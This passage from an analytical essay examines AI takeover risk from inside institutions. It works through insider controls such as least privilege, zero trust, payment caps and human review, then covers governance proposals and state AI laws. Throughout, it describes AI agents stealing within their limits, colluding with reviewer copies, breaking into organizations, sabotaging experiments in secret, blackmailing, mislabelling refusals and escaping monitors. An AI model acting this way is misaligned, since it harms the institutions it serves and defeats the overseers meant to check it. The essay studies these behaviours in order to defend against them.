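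A self-replicating system would be a harder problem, because it could keep making copies on rented or hacked computers. The flat 60 percent in the worked split could be badly wrong here, because the same defense might remove nearly all of this risk or very little of it. If hardening stops 60 percent of new copies, and each copy would otherwise start two more before someone shuts it down, an average of 0.8 survive per copy and the population dies out. If each copy would otherwise start three, the average is 1.2 and the population keeps growing.

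Human misuse adds to the risk from outside institutions, though perhaps less to the risk of takeover than to the risk of catastrophe in general. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models as very low, but it rated the risk of people using them to make novel chemical or biological weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty. By June, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Using a model to kill millions would be a catastrophe but not an AI takeover. Misuse would lead to takeover if a person told a model to seize power and then couldn't stop it.

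People who misuse a model may also have been given access to it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on its human-feedback platforms for eleven months. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms. Anyone among them who asked for help with a weapon would have been a human insider using an obedient model. Better defenses around Anthropic's network would not have stopped that person, but air filters could still have protected the victims.

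Premise 4, that inside routes carry a large share of the risk, is probably true if it refers to where paths to takeover begin. The most capable models start in laboratories with a great deal of computing power, and many other models would have to gain some institution's trust to become nearly as dangerous. The strong version of the argument requires that most of the risk stay inside until the end, and there is much less evidence for that. Someone who expects powerful open-weight models to spread quickly could reasonably reject the premise even about where paths begin.

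### A comparison with coups

The history of people seizing power from the inside might seem a better guide than invented numbers. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders, such as other members of the government or the armed forces, removed 205 of them (68 percent) in coups. Popular uprisings removed 32 (11 percent). Another 30 left under public pressure to democratize, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

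The 68 percent is weak evidence for the 70/20/10 split. Svolik's count covers only leaders who fell, so it gives insiders' share of successes but not how often insiders or outsiders tried and failed. It also measures something much smaller than AI takeover. A coup can succeed by replacing a leader with his defense minister, who may fall to the next coup, and most of the country may carry on as before.

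AI plotters also differ from human ones. A general who turns on the president often has soldiers who are personally loyal to him, whereas an AI system may lose its authority when an administrator closes its account. But a general has to recruit other officers, any of whom might report him, while copies of one model might not need to recruit anybody. The first difference makes a takeover harder for an AI and the second makes it easier, and there is no obvious way to work out which effect is larger.

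The count also depends on which step is treated as decisive. In Egypt in 2011, Hosni Mubarak handed power to the generals after 18 days of mass protests. The pressure came from outside the regime, but he may have fallen because the army refused to save him. Classifying such a case as a coup or an uprising requires judging whether the army or the protests mattered more, and the attack in *AI 2027* requires a similar judgment.

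The share of insiders in Svolik's figures probably also reflects how hard dictators work to stop everyone else. A ruler with a large police force and a ban on public meetings makes uprisings difficult, so the people still able to remove him are disproportionately his own officials. The police are still useful to him. Hardening has the same effect in the first worked split. It cuts the total risk from 100 units to 64 but leaves the 40 units that are inside throughout unchanged, so their share rises from 40 to 62.5 percent.

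## What limits an AI system that already has access

In the hypothetical split of takeover risk, hardening against outsiders left 40 units of risk because they come from AI systems that don't need to break in. Reducing that risk means giving those systems less access or checking how they use it. Security engineers developed ways to do both for people and ordinary software long before companies had AI agents.

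### Security without a perimeter

*Least privilege* means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. It is a standard control in the security catalogue from NIST, the US standards agency. STIG Viewer's copy of the catalogue, *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, applies the rule to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users". The rule therefore already covers an AI agent working under an employee's account, unlike the insider threat rules that mention only "a person".

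Under least privilege, the bank's payment agent could pay approved suppliers but couldn't add a supplier, change a supplier's account number or raise its own limits. Any of those permissions would let it greatly expand its power.

*Separation of duties* means splitting a sensitive action so that no single party can complete it alone. The catalogue also applies the rule to security staff, so that whoever manages access doesn't manage the audits. The rule is meant to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion", in the wording that STIG Viewer reproduces. That wording leaves out parties who collude, which is a concern when a job is split between two copies of one model. As the reviewer calculation showed, a second copy adds little protection if it may share the first one's aim.

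*Zero trust* is an approach to security in which a request is not trusted just because it comes from inside an organization's network. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) compares the older approach to an airport where everyone passes through one checkpoint and is then trusted throughout the boarding area. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each protected resource and assumes that an attacker is already inside the network.

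When the payment agent asks to open the supplier list, a gate in front of the list holds the request while a program called the policy engine decides whether to allow it. The engine uses the bank's rules and details such as the time, the device and the account's past behavior. If it approves the request, the agent gets access to that list only, and only for that session, just as permission to send payments doesn't give it access to payroll.

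Under zero trust, an organization must still grant some accounts access. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious insider may be able to reach whatever their account is allowed to access, such as the employee database for someone in human resources. They expect the policy engine to help by detecting unusual behavior. That works less well against an agent that was misaligned from its first day, because its normal behavior already includes the misconduct. Zero trust would block the payment agent from accessing payroll, but would probably allow it to make an improper payment to an approved supplier.

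The policy engine is also an obvious target, since an administrator who can change its rules can let anything through. Rose and colleagues want the organization to log and audit every change. They noted in 2020 that organizations were already using AI and other software agents to manage security, sometimes in place of a human administrator. They worried that an outsider might trick such an agent into misusing its privileges. An AI agent that runs a company's policy engine has insider access to everything the engine controls, and if the agent is misaligned, it could misuse that access without being tricked.

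### Limits on the payment agent

Suppose the bank's agent pays 400 invoices a day, averaging $2,000 each, for an ordinary total of $800,000. The bank caps each payment at $10,000. Its payment system accepts one payment every five seconds for eight hours, which allows 5,760 payments a day. If the agent used all of them for theft, the largest possible daily loss would be

5,760 × $10,000 = $57.6 million.

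A cap per payment is therefore weak protection against a fast agent, which can send more payments. If the bank adds a cap of $1 million per day, the largest daily loss falls from about $58 million to $1 million. The daily cap has to cover the bank's whole account, because 50 copies of the agent with a $1 million cap each could still take $50 million. The cap also has to be enforced by software that the agent can't change.

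The daily cap causes no delay on an ordinary day. But if month-end invoices come to $1.5 million, $500,000 has to wait. An ordinary day leaves only $200,000 of the cap unused, so the bank needs three more working days to clear the backlog.

Suppose the bank also requires sign-off from someone who doesn't share the agent's model, such as a clerk who compares each invoice with the delivery. If the clerk misses 10 percent of improper payments and the bank suspends the agent the first time the clerk catches one, an average of 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11 improper payments get through before the suspension, costing the bank about $1,100. If the reviewer is instead an AI model that has a 5 percent chance of sharing the agent's aim but is otherwise as careful as the clerk, the average loss is about $51,000. Almost all of that comes from the 5 percent of cases in which the reviewer approves everything up to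 the daily cap.

| Rules in force | Largest loss in a day | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 cap per payment | $57.6 million | Larger payments need another route |
| The same, plus a $1 million daily cap | $1 million | Up to three working days' delay after a busy month-end |
| Both caps, plus a clerk who approves every payment | $1 million if the clerk misses everything, but about $1,100 on average | Every payment waits for a clerk |

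At four minutes per invoice, the clerk's job would take about 27 hours a day, so the bank would need more than three full-time clerks. Checking only payments above $5,000 would take less time, but the agent could keep its thefts below that amount. Clerks could avoid this problem by checking a random one in ten payments after the money has gone out. This would take less than three hours a day and delay nobody. An agent that made 30 improper payments would have a 6 percent chance of escaping notice. The bank would lose some money before it found out, but the daily cap would limit how much.

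The caps don't prevent slow theft. An agent that diverted 1 percent of an ordinary day's payments would take $8,000 a day, or $2 million over 250 working days, without coming near either limit. It might also wait for a bigger opportunity. Martin and Mercer warn that people may trust a language model too much because it is usually right, and could then miss one very damaging lie. A manager who raises the cap every year because the agent has been reliable would increase the amount that a waiting agent could eventually steal.

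Payments are easy to limit because a bank can count money and sometimes recover it. Nobody can set a daily cap on how much an intelligence summary misleads its readers or a safety experiment understates a danger. The nearest equivalent is probably having someone redo a sample of the work from the original reports or data, which is much slower than checking an invoice. Researchers in AI control are also developing technical protocols for getting useful work from models that might be misaligned.

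### Proposals for agencies and laboratories

Pistillo and colleagues want the US government to keep checking a model's reliability after buying it. The government already vets many of its cleared staff continuously. For AI models, they recommend adversarial tests that imitate the job the model will do, monitoring that can promptly block harmful actions, and further controls in case a model gets past both. They also want each agency to write down in advance which behaviors disqualify a model from access, and how staff should contain the model, withdraw its permissions and review what happened.

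The written list may be the most useful part. When OpenAI staff traced suspicious traffic to their own agents in June 2026, they had to judge whether it was serious enough to stop the run, and they judged wrongly. If they had agreed on a rule earlier, they might not have had to make that judgment.

Misconduct by one copy of a model is a reason to suspend every copy, which makes withdrawing access harder. An agency that wants to be able to suspend them all has to limit how much it relies on the model.

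Stix and colleagues propose that AI companies extend their safety policies to cover internal use explicitly, and test each new model for scheming before employees start using it. Companies would grant access to the model in tiers, depending on what each person needs. A new team would supervise the model's use, and a board would oversee decisions about internal deployment. Before internal use begins, the company would share a description of the model and its safeguards with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. It would also prepare emergency plans with governments. Stix and colleagues drew on the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, which already restrict what companies may do before a product reaches the public.

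The combined measures have been compared to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the others. That works only if the holes are in different places. If a company used one model to run the scheming tests, watch the logs and brief the board, every slice might have the same hole. A board can also fail for human reasons, as the committee in *AI 2027* does when it votes to keep using a model it has grounds to distrust.

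Delaney and colleagues propose that a company write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would argue that this use is safe, with evidence about *means* (what harm the model could do), *motive* (whether it shows any tendency to do harm) and *opportunity* (what its permissions and the company's monitoring would let it do). Evidence about motive would include "honeypot" tests, in which researchers give a model a tempting chance to misbehave. Evidence about opportunity would include tests of the monitoring, which could help explain why Anthropic's monitor blocks so few of its agents' actions.

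The same report would cover employees who might misuse or steal the model. Delaney and colleagues would send that part to regulators confidentially, because a description of the safeguards could help a dishonest employee get around them.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies most of its duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires them to publish and follow a plan that covers catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The plan must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively within the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, the company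 must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of internal-use risk.

The law's definitions leave large gaps for AI insiders. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so a company doesn't have to publish the report required at deployment for a model it uses only internally. The summaries on internal use are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The law also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, which presumably excludes much military use.

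Companies must report only quite serious incidents. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company without hurting anyone could therefore fall outside both definitions, unless it had also deceived its developer in this way.

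New York's RAISE Act uses substantially the same text, according to Delaney and colleagues. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the same duty to manage the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. The summaries will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The legislature's stated intent is "to create more transparency", according to the text published by the New York State Senate.

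Illinois passed its own law in July 2026. An earlier version of the bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, also contains the clause on circumventing oversight. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good grounds to believe one has occurred, whereas California allows 15 days after discovery.

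The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to manage risks from their development and use, but Delaney and colleagues note that it doesn't specify whether internal use counts. The accompanying Code of Practice, however, defines "use" to include use by the developer. It also treats models as possible insiders, since the insider threats it requires companies to guard against include "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models".

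| Rules | Duty on internal use | Who receives the information | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Publish and follow a plan; summarize risk assessments, by default every three months | Office of Emergency Services | No minimum standard for the plan |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No minimum standard for the plan |
| Illinois | Much the same, plus an annual audit | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | The audits start in 2028 at the earliest |
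| EU Code of Practice | Describe how the model is used, including to develop or oversee other models; protect against models as insiders | European AI Office | Binds only companies that sign it |

Illinois requires companies to undergo an independent audit every year, while California and New York ask them only to describe how they use outside assessors, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a "self-described policy commitment". Illinois's annual audits start in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have proven competence in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The company must then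 publish a summary and a redacted report (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

An audit of this kind mainly tests whether a company has complied with the law and kept its own promises. A company with a weak plan could follow it and pass. The three state laws also regulate developers, not their customers, so they don't require a bank or a ministry to limit an agent it has bought.

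### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after AI agents at both Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into other organizations, Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would match this, the news agency ANI reported.

Unlike an annual auditor, an embedded evaluator who sees the logs every week might notice that an agent's permissions are growing, or ask about a strange message board before the agents use it to plan an attack. The evaluator could also compare what the company tells regulators with what its staff do. But the company grants this access voluntarily and can withdraw it.

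Neither company seems to have published findings from an embedded evaluator by early October. The closest example is METR's heavily redacted October assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which took 11 weeks and so must have begun before the promises. If the embedded evaluators work under similar terms, the public will learn their conclusions but often won't be able to check the reasoning behind them. The arrangement's value would then depend heavily on who chooses the evaluators and whether they are free to displease the company hosting them.

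### Who watches the overseer

Most of these measures give somebody more power. A policy engine controls what everyone in a company may open, a monitoring system records what they do, and a state office receives reports that the public can't read. Buterin's warning that the center is often the source of risk applies to all of them. His examples in *d/acc* are that research funded by several major governments may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

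His objection is stronger if the overseer relies on AI. A misaligned model that ran the monitoring for a whole government would have information on which agencies suspected it, and could approve its own requests. It could also release a thousand agents as easily as the central system had restricted them.

Buterin nevertheless says he could accept one central power if liability rules weren't enough. A chip in industrial AI hardware would keep the hardware running only if it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Requiring all three signatures applies separation of duties on a global scale. The signatures wouldn't name a particular device, so the three bodies could stop all the hardware or none of it, and couldn't use the system to disable only a rival's hardware.

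Because of that protection against abuse, the three bodies couldn't stop one misaligned system without also stopping the AI that hospitals and defenders use. The design also makes a mistaken stop fairly easy, because any one body can cause it. If each body wrongly withheld its signature once in 200 weeks on average, the chance of at least one mistaken stop in a year would be 1 − 0.995<sup>156</sup>, or 54 percent.

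But many inside measures need no central authority. Every bank can cap its own agent's payments and hire its own clerk. If a thousand institutions each limited their own agents, they would form a decentralized defense against insiders, which is quite close to what d/acc is meant to achieve. Sandboxing, which is already on Buterin's list, can work this way too.

The conflict is sharper over things an institution can't check for itself. A bank can see what its agent does with payments, but it can't examine how the developer trained the model or what an unreleased successor is doing in the developer's data center. Examining those things requires either legal power or the developer's permission. Dividing that job among several states, the European AI Office and outside evaluators would make it harder for a single overseer to abuse its position or miss a problem. At present, though, much of what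 the regulators receive comes from the same source, the companies' own summaries.

### Different models in different institutions

Using many different models would also avoid depending on a single one. Suppose that five important institutions use AI agents, and that each model has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned. If all five institutions use the same model, there is a 10 percent chance that all their agents are misaligned. If they use five different models whose chances of being misaligned are independent, the chance that all five are misaligned falls to 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one is misaligned rises from 10 to 41 percent.

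Diversity among AI systems makes it less likely that all of them fail together, but more likely that at least one fails. This helps against a takeover that needs many institutions at once, such as Christiano's cascade of failing automated systems. If one leading laboratory is enough for a takeover, diversity increases the risk, because each additional laboratory with a capable model is another place where things can go wrong.

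The calculation also assumes the models go wrong independently. If similar training creates a 5 percent chance that all of them become misaligned together, adding suppliers cannot bring the chance of total failure below 5 percent.

There is some evidence that models from different companies misbehave differently. In the tests by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro often sabotaged an experiment in secret, which almost none of the other models did. Models from companies other than Anthropic were also much less likely than Claude Mythos Preview to mislabel a Claude model's refusals, so a reviewer from one of those companies would usually have given the honest label. Companies choose which values to train into their models, so it seems plausible that the models' aims differ too.

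Other results suggest that using models from different developers helps less than it appears to. Models from most of the developers in Anthropic's experiment resorted to blackmail. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to share more of their mistakes, and Hossain and colleagues found that the leading judges they tested shared many mistakes, even across companies. If that continues, models from competing companies may share more of their mistakes as they improve, and having several suppliers will give banks and ministries less independence between their models.

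Nobody has measured how often capable models from different companies would share a hidden aim, which matters more for takeover than shared mistakes do. A bank choosing an AI reviewer for its payment agent could plant improper invoices and count how many get past both models. That count would be a better guide to their shared errors than knowing that different companies made them. But it wouldn't reveal an aim that both models were hiding, so the bank would still have a reason to keep a human clerk.
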